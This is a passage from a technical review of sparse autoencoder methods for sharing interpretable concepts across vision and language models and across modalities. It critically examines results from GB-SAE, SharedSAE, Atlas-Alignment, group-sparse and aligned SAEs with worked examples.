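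In such a dictionary, latents are less consistent for images than for text. In an ordinary SAE at layer 15, the texts that activate a latent scored 0.87 for how closely related they are, but the image patches scored only 0.49. A latent for a park bench, for example, might also be active on the grass. Liao and colleagues reasoned that when loosely related patches activate a latent, its meaning becomes unclear in text as well, so they added two penalties that apply only to patches.

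The method first groups each image's patches into regions, based on how strongly the model's attention links two patches and how close together they are. The first penalty, group sparsity, favors using the same latents throughout a region. In its general form, it takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared values across the group, then adds the results for all latents. Using one latent on two patches therefore adds less than using a different latent on each, just as the joint length penalty pushes a crosscoder toward shared latents. The second penalty, exclusive sparsity, discourages using one latent in several regions. It squares the sum of a latent's values across regions, so one latent with the value 1 in two regions adds 2² = 4, while two latents that each have the value 1 in a single region add 1² + 1² = 2 in total.

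With these penalties, the overlap between the best latent's patches and a visual concept's true region rose from an mIoU of 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15, and the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance. The penalties optimize for something close to this overlap, but none of them applies to text, so the effect on text is less expected. Liao and colleagues had one model describe the image regions that activate a latent, and a second, text-only model compare those descriptions with the texts that activate it. The share of latents with the same meaning in images and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5, and the average gain in consistency was 3.1%.

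These gains are much smaller than SPARC's jump from 0.17 to 0.80, but they measure something that the training did not impose. The setting was also easier than pairing DINOv2 with a separate text encoder, because Qwen2.5-VL had already learned to process images and text together.

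## Can one set of concept vectors serve several models, including new ones?

In the universal sparse autoencoder and in SPARC, the models share only the numbering of the latents, and each model has its own dictionary vectors. If the models shared the vectors too, a single vector could represent dog faces, for example, in every model, including one that was not included in the training.

Either kind of sharing could save work by letting researchers label each concept only once. A dictionary has thousands of latents, and researchers usually have a language model write and test a description of each one. If a new model can be added to a finished dictionary, researchers can reuse the existing descriptions.

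### One dictionary in a common space

A vector from DINOv2's activation space means nothing in SigLIP's, so a common dictionary needs a common space. Zhu and Luo create one with random matrices in their Gated Bottleneck SAE (GB-SAE). They trained it on ImageNet, using final-layer activations from the supervised ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. It works like this:

- Projection: a_i = P_i x_i. A fixed random matrix P_i, different for each model, turns the activation x_i into a list of 768 numbers.
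- Encoder: z_i = TopK(ReLU(W a_i + b)). All models use the same W and b. The dictionary has 6,144 latents, of which at most 32 are active.
- Gate: every latent has a learned number g between 0 and 1, the same for all models and images. It splits the latent's value z into a shared part, gz, and a private part, (1 − g)z.
- Decoder: the shared parts go to one dictionary that serves all models, and the private parts go to a dictionary that belongs to model i. The sum of the two outputs is the reconstruction of a_i.

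For example, if a latent has the value 4 and a gate of 0.9, the reconstruction includes its shared vector with weight 3.6 and its private vector with weight 0.4.

The random projections roughly preserve the distances between one model's activations, but they don't line up the models with each other. That is left to the loss, which has four terms:

- Total error: the squared error of the reconstruction from both dictionaries.
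- Shared error (weight 0.5): the squared error when only the shared dictionary contributes. This term keeps the private dictionaries from taking over.
- Alignment (weight 1.3): for each pair of models, 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their shared codes for the same patch, plus a smaller penalty for unequal values on latents that both use.
- Gate (weight 0.2): the average of g(1 − g), which is 0 for a gate at 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. This term pushes each latent to be either clearly shared or clearly private.

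Zhu and Luo acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the weight of the gate penalty, and they found that too large a weight closes the gates early and ruins the alignment between models. The gate's value is also ambiguous, because a gate of 0.1 with a shared vector of length 10 contributes exactly as much as a gate of 1 with the same vector scaled to length 1. Unless training fixes the lengths of the vectors, which the published description doesn't mention, a nearly closed gate doesn't prove that a concept is private.

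### What the shared R² measures

GB-SAE reaches an average R² of 0.60 with both dictionaries and about 0.54 with the shared one alone. Zhu and Luo also measured the earlier methods on the same three models:

| Method | R² from the model's own code | R² from another model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE for each model | 0.71 | – |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC | 0.55 | 0.41 |
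| GB-SAE, both dictionaries | 0.60 | not reported |
| GB-SAE, shared dictionary only | 0.54 | not reported |

(The published table prints two cross-model values beside three methods. An ordinary SAE can't have one, so they must belong to the other two.)

They compare the 0.54 with the 0.20 and the 0.41 and conclude that GB-SAE does much better where it matters most, but these figures come from different tests. The earlier methods had to predict one model's activations from another model's code. GB-SAE reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own code, which could work even if no latent fired in two models for the same patch.

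Suppose that, after projection, dogs have the direction (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B. If both models have the same code for a dog, the shared dictionary returns the same vector for both. The best compromise is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each model. If A uses latent 12, with the vector (1, 0), and B uses latent 700, with the vector (0, 1), both errors are zero, but the models have no latent for dogs in common.

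The best common output for three models is the average of their activations, which explains only a third of their variance if the activations are unrelated. The random projections should make them unrelated, and when Zhu and Luo searched for the same image among another model's projected activations, they did hardly better than chance. An R² of 0.54 is therefore too high for the three models to have identical codes. The codes must differ in which latents are active or how strongly, and with 6,144 latents, each model could have many of its own.

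The split between 0.54 and 0.60 also depends on the loss, because the shared error term trains the shared dictionary to reconstruct as much as possible. When Zhu and Luo gave this term more weight, the shared dictionary's R² held steady, but searches across models became much less accurate. This suggests that the shared R² does not measure agreement between the models.

Those searches are a more direct test of agreement. The researchers took the shared reconstruction of an image from one model and searched for the most similar reconstruction from another. This beat chance by up to two orders of magnitude. When they added a fourth model, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and searched about 5,000 images, the right image came first 3% of the time (0.02% by chance) and was in the top 50 21% of the time (1% by chance). So there is some agreement, but it is weak. Searches using SPARC's codes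 for DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder found the right photograph 72% of the time in a collection of similar size, but that task was easier because the codes described whole images and involved only two models. Neither SPARC nor the universal sparse autoencoder was a baseline in this test.

Two further tests did include both methods, and GB-SAE came first in each. With a trained linear layer on top, GB-SAE found the right image 99% of the time, but the projected activations reached 96% with the same kind of layer and no dictionary. In ImageNet classification, GB-SAE's features reached 86% accuracy, while the projected activations averaged 76%. But GB-SAE's features average the reconstructions from all three models, and the ViT's projected activations alone reached 85%. A fairer baseline would average or join the three models' projected activations.

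The shared latents carry information useful for classification. Zhu and Luo trained a linear classifier on each model's projected activations, then applied it to GB-SAE's reconstructions. The predicted class stayed the same for 62% to 88% of images, depending on the model, when they kept only the ten most influential shared latents, and for only 26% to 48% when they removed those ten. A dictionary of random vectors did worse. But each model had its own classifier and its own ranking of latents, so the ten could be different in every model.

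### Fitting CLIP to the finished dictionary

The main evidence for reuse comes from CLIP's image encoder, which was not among the training models. Zhu and Luo froze GB-SAE's encoder, gate and shared dictionary. They replaced the random projection with a linear adapter (a matrix trained for CLIP) and added a private dictionary. After four or five epochs, the shared dictionary had an R² of 0.48 or 0.50, depending on the weight of the shared error. They take this as evidence that the shared vectors can express what CLIP represents.

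The private dictionary matters much more here than in the three original models. The shared and private dictionaries together had an R² of 0.83, and the shared dictionary alone accounts for about 60% of that, compared with 90% in the original models.

The total R² of 0.83 is also surprisingly high, since the ordinary SAEs that Zhu and Luo treat as an upper bound reached only 0.71 on the original models. CLIP may be easier to reconstruct, but the adapter may also have made the task easier. GB-SAE reconstructs the projected activation. If the same holds for CLIP, the adapter shapes the target as well as the input. In the extreme case, it could turn every activation into a multiple of one dictionary vector. The reconstruction would then be nearly perfect, even though the adapter had discarded almost all of CLIP's information. The published description doesn't specify whether the R² refers to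 the adapter's output or to CLIP's original activations.

Zhu and Luo did not train the same adapter with a frozen dictionary of random vectors as a control. They used a random dictionary only in the classification test above. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze random dictionary vectors in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained only the rest. With 160 active latents out of 73,728, a fully trained SAE had an R² of 0.85. Random vectors drawn evenly from all directions reached 0.43, and random vectors drawn to match the spread of the activations reached 0.57. SAEs whose dictionaries had learned no concepts therefore explained about half the variance.

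GB-SAE has far fewer active latents, so its random control would probably score lower. A rough estimate starts with 6,144 random vectors in 768 dimensions and keeps the 32 with the highest cosines to a given activation, using the cosines as the latent values. Their squares add up to about S = 0.35, and at the best overall scale the reconstruction explains S / (1 + S), or about 26%. (For the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, the same formula gives 41%, close to the 43% they measured.) CLIP's 0.48 to 0.50 is well above 26%, but the estimate doesn't include a trained adapter, which could also raise a random dictionary's score.

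Another useful control would be a dictionary trained on DINOv2 alone. If CLIP fitted it equally well, joint training would have added nothing, and the result would show that a linear map can connect two vision models, which the 96% retrieval already suggests.

### Shared numbers across four language models

SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, is a shared dictionary for language models. It shares only the latent numbers, but it comes with a much more thorough audit. The researchers used the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and took activations from about 85% of the way through each network. Each training step works like this:

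- Match the text. One model may treat "1989" as a single piece and another as "198" and "9". The method groups pieces until every model's group spells the same text, and uses the activation at the end of each group.
- Score the latents. Each model's own encoder gives a value to each of the 32,768 latents.
- Select 128 of them. Half the time, the method scales each model's list of values to length 1, adds up the lists and keeps the highest sums. The other half, one model picked at random selects alone. Either way, the selection applies to all four models.
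- Decode. Each model's decoder reconstructs its activation from its own code, and also from every other model's code after matching the code's overall size.

The selection step fixes two weaknesses of SPARC's common mask. First, scaling keeps Gemma, whose activations are far larger than those of the other models, from dominating the vote. In a version without scaling, Gemma had 93% of the total vote. Second, letting one model select alone prepares the dictionary for ordinary use, when only one model is running.

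| Method | R² from own code, model selects alone | R² from another model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.83 | – |
| SharedSAE | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| SPARC | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Sharing therefore lowers R² by only about 3%. The cross-model values for SharedSAE and SPARC are somewhat inflated, because the target model helps select the latents and supplies the activation's overall size. This also weakens the comparison between an earlier SharedSAE, which reached 0.73, and a linear regression from one model's activations to another's, which reached 0.61. No such comparison was available for the universal sparse autoencoder.

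Ognev and colleagues ran a stricter test without this help. They selected latents using one model alone, turned the resulting code into an activation with a second model's decoder, and ran the second model from there. This scored 94% on average, where 0% means no better than inserting the average activation and 100% means no loss in predicting the next word piece. The second model's own code scored 95% to 97%. Using the other model's code instead roughly doubled the change in the second model's predicted probabilities, so something is lost. Still, this is the best evidence so far that one model's code can stand in for another's.

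However, selecting common latents was not enough to make the codes interchangeable. Translation also depended on the cross-reconstruction term in the loss. In a smaller experiment without that term, the R² for reconstruction from another model's code fell from 0.60 to 0.04, while reconstruction from a model's own code hardly changed.

### An audit without the common selection

Because a joint vote guarantees common latents, Ognev and colleagues repeated their measurements with each model selecting alone, the test that was missing for SPARC's images and captions. The last column shows separately trained SAEs, with each latent paired with its best match in another model:

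| Measure | SharedSAE | SPARC | Universal SAE | Separate SAEs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents out of 128 that all four models select for the same text | 59 | 49 | 50 | – |
| Median correlation of a latent's values, joint selection | 0.90 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Median correlation of a latent's values, separate selection | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

SPARC looks better than SharedSAE with joint selection, but its median correlation falls to zero with separate selection. Its models still select 49 latents in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance, so SPARC did learn something shared. When Gemma selects alone, it uses only 7,719 of SPARC's latents, and its values on those latents correlate with the other models' at 0.74 to 0.77. The median is zero because the other three models also use tens of thousands of rare latents on which they don't agree. The comparison is also somewhat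 unfair, because in these measurements SPARC was trained for 8 epochs and a universal sparse autoencoder for 32, while SharedSAE was trained for about 60.

SharedSAE's 0.79 is about as high as the 0.77 the researchers found between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, whose latents were matched after training. By this measure, different models agree on the shared latents about as closely as two training runs on one model do on theirs. But SharedSAE, unlike the two separate SAEs, was trained to produce this agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that its training optimizes both the choice of latents and their values.

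The four models share the geometry of their dictionary vectors much less completely than the numbering of their latents. If the geometry were fully shared, two latents with similar vectors in Qwen would also have similar vectors in Llama. Across the latents that all four models use, these patterns of similarity had an average agreement of 0.31, compared with 0 for shuffled latents. This weak agreement is a further reason to doubt that a single set of vectors could serve all four models without loss.

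Very few latents are specific to one model. At first, 1,144 seemed to be, because only one model selected them regularly, but most of these had closely correlated values in the other models. The researchers examined the 66 that did not, using the encoders' values before any selection, and found that only 24 responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. The models may still have more concepts of their own than this count suggests, because the loss favors latents that help all four.

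Agreement about meaning is better evidence because it is harder to build into the training. For 90 latents, the researchers wrote a separate label from each model's strongest examples and compared the labels only afterwards. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the 90. The researchers had chosen these from latents with broad use and high correlations, so the rate for a typical latent is probably lower.

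Results were weaker in a sample of 100 latents across all frequencies. Only 17% had a common description that clearly identified the latent in at least one model, or 30% when descriptions could come from each model's examples. The common descriptions that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four, so they usually fit the other models too. In separate SAEs, only 4% to 10% of descriptions were clear enough for the model they came from, so the main difficulty seems to be automatic labeling rather than sharing.

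The latents' effects on the output are less similar across models. The researchers added a latent's vector to each model's activations and listed the 30 word pieces it made more likely. The typical overlap between two models was 19%, compared with 0% for mismatched latents. This understates the similarity, since a latent for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Steering with latents for broad topics, such as geology or religion, moved most of the models toward the topic, but steering with latents that detect particular words, such as month names, never did.

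Ognev and colleagues conclude only that one can learn a shared dictionary for the models they tested. They don't claim to have confirmed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and they say there is still no measure of agreement that is independent of the shared machinery.

### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

To add a model to SharedSAE, the researchers freeze everything belonging to the existing models and train an encoder and a decoder for the new one. During this training, the old models select the latents half the time and the new model selects them the other half. The new model gets its own 32,768 vectors and reuses only the latents' index numbers. GB-SAE's test with CLIP instead keeps the shared vectors unchanged and adds only a new adapter and a private dictionary.

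They left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three and then added the fourth. The added model's R² was 97% to 98% of what its own SAE reached, and its values correlated with the other models' as strongly (0.79) as if it had been included from the start. Qwen3.5 2B, which mostly uses a different kind of attention, also reached 97% of its own SAE's R². Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Hunyuan 1.8B, a model from another company, reached a slightly higher R² than their own SAEs.

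A high R² alone would be weak evidence here, because a new decoder can give any latent whatever vector the new model needs. The correlation is more informative because it was measured on text that the new encoder had not trained on, so the new model's activations must contain enough information to predict when the old models' latents are active. The new model might still not use the same concepts in its own computations.

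Reusing labels may not require knowing whether joint training created the agreement between models or it already existed. A description such as "dream-related experiences" is useful if it correctly predicts when the latent is active in the new model. The origin of the agreement matters more if somebody wants to change a model's behavior through the latent, or to conclude that two models work the same way internally.

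### What labeling once would save

Four separate SAEs of SharedSAE's size have 131,072 latents to describe, while the shared dictionary has 32,768. A fifth model would require another 32,768 descriptions if it had its own SAE, but none if it used the shared dictionary. Training takes little time by comparison, since each of the four left-out models took less than 50 minutes to add on one GPU. But sharing saves work only for latents that have a reliable description, and someone still has to check whether that description holds in the new model.

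Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call the repeated work of interpreting every new model a "transparency tax", and propose reusing an existing SAE instead of training a new one. Their atlas is an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 labeled latents. They ran 500,000 short texts through Gemma and a new model, recorded the highest value of each atlas latent and each neuron in the new model for each text, and fitted a matrix from the atlas to the new model. To find the new model's direction for chess, they set the atlas latent for chess to 1 and all others to 0, and multiplied by this matrix. They estimate that interpreting a new model this way takes 10 to 100 times fewer resources.

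The best matrix was restricted to behave like a rotation. In the most impressive test, it found the right neuron in Llama 3.1 8B almost every time. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right neuron's rank) was 0.97, compared with 0.03 for ordinary linear regression. But the random baseline of 0.015 corresponds to choosing among only the 454 neurons that had passed a quality filter, and the test texts were selected because they activated the neuron in question most strongly. Translating Gemma's activations for those texts back into Llama's should therefore recover the neuron, even if no single label transfers between the models.

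In a more relevant test for labels, Puri and colleagues translated an atlas latent's direction into the new model. They ranked texts by how well the model's activations matched that direction, and checked whether texts that activate the latent in Gemma came first. The average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49 in eight models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Qwen and Llama. Chance would give 0.046 and a perfect ranking 1. Atlas labels are therefore good hints about what translated directions represent in a new model, but not yet reliable descriptions.

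The translated directions also work for steering. Across ten concepts, with the best steering strength for each, they achieved 24% of the possible increase in the share of generated texts that expressed the concept in GPT-2, and 85% in Llama when the researchers steered five layers at once. Random directions achieved less than 2%. This measure doesn't account for fluency.

Ognev and colleagues tried a similar linear map as a low-compute way to add Gemma to a SharedSAE trained on the other three models. The reconstruction reached only 69% of the R² of Gemma's own SAE, compared with 98% for a newly trained encoder and decoder. The correlation with the other models' latents fell much less, from 0.79 to 0.72. Replacing a model's activations with their reconstruction therefore requires the extra training, but reusing labels alone may not.

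## What happens when images and captions in one embedding space are made to use the same concepts?

CLIP turns a photograph or a caption into a single vector, called an embedding, in one common space. An ordinary SAE trained on that space could use one latent for both photographs of dogs and captions about dogs, but it mostly uses separate latents for images and text. Latent 12 might be active for photographs of dogs and latent 700 for captions about dogs. This separation is called the modality split. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on about 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, another image-and-text model. They gave each latent a modality score, which is its average value on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and on text. A latent that averages 0.03 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.75. In all four models,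 the scores cluster near 0 and 1, and the latents that contribute most to reconstruction have the scores closest to 0 or 1.

An image latent and a text latent can still be related. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a bridge score, which multiplies how strongly two latents are active together in an image and its caption by the cosine similarity of their dictionary vectors. Many image latents had high bridge scores with text latents, and many dictionary vectors barely distinguished images from text. They suggest that in such cases the TopK cutoff, which keeps only the K largest activations, makes a latent active for only one modality. Suppose a latent for dogs scores 0.19 on typical dog photographs and 0.21 on typical captions about dogs, and needs 0.20 to be among the K largest. It is then active only for the captions, even though its direction is nearly neutral between images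 and text.

If this is the main cause, the SAE creates the split, and better training should remove it. Alternatively, CLIP may represent dogs in photographs and dogs in captions along different directions, in which case two latents describe it accurately. Researchers argued for both positions in 2026.

### Rewarding common latents

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the split to the training objective. An ordinary SAE gains nothing by using the same latents for a photograph and its caption, so they added a term that rewards this. Their group-sparse autoencoder receives an image embedding x and the embedding y of its caption as a pair. Both pass through the same encoder and decoder, apart from a separate bias vector for each modality. The loss is

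L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i √(z_x,i² + z_y,i²)

where z_x,i and z_y,i are the values of latent i in the two codes. The last term is called the L2,1 penalty. Like the joint length penalty in a crosscoder, it is smaller when the photograph and the caption use one latent than when they use two.

The second change is a random mask. At each training step on CLIP, it disables a fifth of the latents, the same ones for the photograph and its caption. TopK then selects 32 of the remaining latents separately for each, whereas SPARC's common mask determines exactly which latents are active for both. The random mask also gives rarely used latents more training, because the usual ones are sometimes disabled.

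Kaushik and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images. They tested zero-shot classification, which compares an image's code with the codes of texts naming each class and picks the class whose text is most similar. If a dictionary were completely split, images and texts would share no active latents, so this kind of classification would be impossible.

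| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE codes | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| Group-sparse codes | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| Group-sparse codes with masking | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| CLIP's own embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The ordinary SAE reaches 30% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its split is far from complete. The new loss closes much of the gap to CLIP on the two easier tests but less than a fifth of it on ImageNet.

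The results are better for CLAP, which puts recordings and text in one space. Accuracy on music genres rose from 37.6% to 70.5% with the penalty alone and to 67.2% with masking, compared with 71.0% for CLAP's own embeddings. On musical instruments, the masked version reached 35.4%, above CLAP's 33.9%. The benefit was small for SigLIP 2. ImageNet accuracy rose from 45.1% to 48.1%, but CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by about one point.

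Such a dictionary can be used to name concepts automatically. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blond hair from CLIP's image embeddings. They named each dictionary vector after the word or phrase with the most similar text embedding, then listed the seven vectors that contributed most to the classifier. The list included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron" with the ordinary SAE, but "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with the masked group-sparse version. The latter names also reflect a known correlation between blond hair and gender in the photographs. An image-only vector apparently gets a poor name because no text embedding is close to it.

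Merging latents seems to be only part of what the method does. In the SigLIP 2 dictionary of 12,288 latents, the number active for both images and text rose from 3,206 to 6,972. The number active for only one fell slightly, from 3,824 to 3,441, while the number never active fell from 5,258 to 1,875, so most of the growth probably came from latents that were previously unused. In a CLIP dictionary trained on COCO, by contrast, the number of image-only latents fell from 2,118 to 603. These counts treat a latent as active for a modality if it fires even once in 10,000 examples, so a latent counted as active for both may still fire much more often for one.

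### What the alignment theorem proves

Kaushik and colleagues also argue mathematically that the split is avoidable. Their theorem assumes that a split dictionary reconstructs every embedding exactly with at most K latents, and that the inner product between each image's embedding and its caption's is above some positive number c. There is then a larger dictionary that still reconstructs every embedding exactly, with at most K + 1 latents per embedding, and in which every image's code overlaps with its caption's.

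The proof builds this dictionary one pair at a time:

- The inner product of the two embeddings is a sum over all combinations of a latent from the image's code and a latent from the caption's code. The total is positive, so at least one image vector and one caption vector have a positive cosine.
- Divide this caption vector into a part along the image vector and a perpendicular remainder.
- Scale the remainder to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.
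- Rewrite the caption's code using the image vector and the remainder in place of the old caption vector.

Suppose the dictionary has the vector (1, 0) for dogs in photographs and (0.5, 0.87) for dogs in captions. The part of the second vector perpendicular to the first points along (0, 1), so the caption can be written as 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.87 × (0, 1). The photograph and the caption now share the first latent, but the caption also needs a new vector, (0, 1), which no photograph uses, for whatever distinguishes dogs in captions from dogs in photographs.

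The added vectors are these remainders, up to one for each training pair. Pairs that use the same two vectors can share a remainder, but CC3M has about 2.8 million pairs, so a dictionary of 8,192 vectors could grow several hundredfold. The guaranteed overlap between the new codes equals the one term chosen from the inner product, which can be tiny. With 32 latents in each code, the inner product is a sum of up to 1,024 terms, so if it totals 0.3, the largest term may be only 0.0003. The proof also selects vectors by cosine, regardless of meaning, so a caption about a dog might activate a latent for photographs of lawns.

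Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the poor alignment comes partly from the bias of SAEs trained only on reconstruction. The theorem supports this only weakly. It shows that exact sparse reconstruction doesn't always require a split, but the split dictionary in the theorem is smaller and uses fewer latents per embedding, so SAE training would tend to favor it. The construction also works when images and captions represent a concept along different directions, as in the example with dogs, so it doesn't show whether they do. The improvement in zero-shot classification is better evidence that useful common latents exist.

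### The Iso-Energy assumption

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) start with a statistical test for whether images and text share a concept. Their Iso-Energy assumption is that a shared concept has the same energy in both, where energy is the average squared value of the concept's latent. For example, if a shared concept's latent has the value 2 on 10% of images and 0 on the rest, its energy is 0.4 on images and should also be 0.4 on captions.

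Their Aligned SAE adds a term to the reconstruction loss:

L = reconstruction error − β × (average cosine similarity between an image's code and its caption's code)

This term is stricter than the assumption. A latent could have the value 1 for half of the photographs and for the captions of the other half. Its energy would be equal across photographs and captions, but it would never be active for both a photograph and its caption, so it would add nothing to the similarity of their codes. The loss therefore requires matched image-caption pairs, and it directly rewards latents that are active for both members of a pair.

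The reward has to be weak. When β was above 0.001, the SAE learned latents that were active for every input, which make all codes similar without representing anything. When β was below 0.0001, the reward had almost no effect on CLIP. The researchers used a value of about 0.0001.

Dhimoïla and colleagues' SAE also selects latents by matching pursuit instead of TopK. Matching pursuit finds the dictionary vector that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of rounds. With 20 active latents, it reconstructs CLIP embeddings better than TopK does, with an R² of 0.86 against 0.78. They acknowledge that matching pursuit may learn near-duplicates of the same vector.

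The first test used artificial embeddings with known concepts. In one dataset, each shared concept had almost the same direction in images and text. The matching accuracy, which compares how the learned and true latents are used, was 0.29 for the ordinary SAE and 0.52 for the aligned one. In the other dataset, the directions differed, and the two SAEs did about equally well (0.83 and 0.81). So an SAE can split a concept that has only one direction, and the aligned SAE's weak reward didn't merge concepts that had two. Even the aligned SAE recovered the first dataset rather poorly.

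### Do common latents carry all the alignment?

Dhimoïla and colleagues then compared ordinary and aligned SAEs on six models. They conclude that latents active in both modalities carry all of the alignment between images and text, and that latents active in only one explain the modality gap, which is the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the space even when the image and text match.

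Two of their measures test the first conclusion. One is the total bridge score for pairs that include at least one common latent, divided by the total for pairs of one-modality latents. The other is how often an image or caption is still matched with its partner among 256 candidates after all the one-modality latents are removed.

| Model | Bridge ratio, ordinary SAE | Bridge ratio, aligned SAE | Recall lost, ordinary SAE | Recall lost, aligned SAE |
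|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 0.33 | 4.23 | 22.4 points | 12.5 points |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 4.09 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 4.07 | 16.02 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

(OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.)

The aligned SAE does better in every row, but "the whole" is too strong. Pairs of one-modality latents still account for about 40% of the bridge total in SigLIP 2, where the ratio is 1.48, and about 19% in the small CLIP. The common side is also defined broadly. A latent counts as common if images contribute 5% to 95% of its energy, and a pair counts as common if at least one of its two latents is.

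The rise in the bridge ratio is partly a direct result of the training loss, which rewards an image and its caption for activating the same latent. A latent that fires for both adds to the common latents' contribution to the bridge total. The recall test depends less on the loss. In five of the six models, removing the one-modality latents lowers recall only a little even with the ordinary SAE, so the common latents in those models were sufficient for most of this task before any alignment.

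Using matching pursuit as the baseline matters too. On the small CLIP, an ordinary TopK SAE had a bridge ratio of 1.98 and lost 5 points of recall, compared with 12.5 for the aligned SAE. In larger dictionaries with 50 active latents, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE matched the aligned SAE's bridge ratio (2.71 against 2.69). The recall figures are hard to compare exactly because TopK reconstructs worse. Still, part of the apparent benefit of alignment seems to come from repairing a split that matching pursuit had made worse.

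The evidence about the modality gap is more convincing. A few one-modality latents have very high energy, and their dictionary vectors are almost the same within each modality. For text, the average cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.96. No two of these text latents are ever active together, and as a group they fire on 46% of all inputs, which would be nearly every caption if half of the inputs were captions. They therefore act much like a constant added to every text embedding. When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all one-modality latents, the distributions of image and text embeddings nearly coincided. The older method of shifting the two averages together left the distributions apart.

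Removing these latents also helps when adding text to an image. To search for a blue version of a red shoe, you can add the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of the photograph. But this also adds the text embedding's constant, so the sum no longer resembles an image embedding. In SigLIP 2, a classifier could distinguish such sums from real images 99% of the time, but only 61% when the researchers added just the text's common latents (guessing would give 50%). Retrieval improved slightly, from 78.7% to 79.8%.

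### One concept, two directions

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question both methods' assumption that a concept has the same direction in images and text. If the directions differ, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity, a common dictionary vector cannot represent the concept accurately.

To measure it, they trained one SAE on COCO images and another on COCO captions, for each of four models. They then looked for image and text latents whose values rise and fall together over matching image-caption pairs, and compared their dictionary vectors. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their vectors (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.42. For policemen, the distance was 0.50. Latent pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer together, but even at correlations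 of 0.8 and above, the distances did not cluster near zero. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

Lee and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training may cause this. Training rewards a high inner product between an image and its caption, and concepts that occur more often and more strongly contribute more to the average inner product. Training therefore aligns the two directions of a common concept such as "person" more strongly than those of a rare one.

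If a concept's image and text directions differ, the reconstruction loss favors splitting it into two latents. Lee and colleagues prove this for very sparse concepts and an SAE with one active latent (Top-1) that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. With n concepts and at least 2n latents, the best dictionary has separate image and text vectors for each concept. With fewer than 2n latents, some directions have to share a vector, and the SAE groups them to lose the least energy.

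This grouping need not follow meaning. Suppose the directions for dog photographs and cat photographs have a cosine of 0.8, those for dog photographs and dog captions have a cosine of 0.5, and all other pairs have lower cosines. Representing two unit vectors with cosine ρ by one latent leaves a total error of 1 − ρ. If the SAE has only three latents for these four directions, two directions must share one. Merging dog and cat photographs gives an error of 0.2, while merging dog photographs with dog captions gives 0.5, so the SAE would learn one latent for photographs of pets and separate latents for dog captions and cat captions.

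A small dictionary can therefore reduce the split, though not reliably. Consistent with this, Kaushik and colleagues found that zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for ordinary SAEs with 64 active latents fell from 35.7% to 30.4% as the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 8,192 latents.

### How strong a penalty merges the two directions?

Lee and colleagues then calculate what the two alignment losses do to a single concept. Suppose it always has strength 1, and its image and text directions have a cosine of ρ. The SAE has three options, which give these values under the group-sparse loss:

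| Solution | Reconstruction error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for image and text | 0 | 2λ |
| One latent, halfway between the directions | 1 − ρ | λ√(1 + ρ) |
| No active latent | 2 | 0 |

With ρ = 0.5, using one latent gives a total loss of 0.5 + 1.22λ. This is less than the 2λ from two separate latents once λ exceeds about 0.65, so the two vectors merge. The merged vector is 30 degrees from each original direction and captures 75% of the energy of each. Once λ exceeds about 1.22, the loss is lowest with no active latent, and the concept disappears from the code.

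For the Iso-Energy loss, Lee and colleagues subtract λ times the product of the latent's values on the image and the caption. With one shared latent, both values are 0.87 and their product is 0.75, so the total loss is 0.5 − 0.75λ. With separate latents, the total is 0, so the vectors merge when λ exceeds about 0.67, again losing a quarter of the energy. The loss that Dhimoïla and colleagues used compares codes scaled to length 1, which raises the subtracted term from 0.75λ to λ and lowers the threshold to 0.5.

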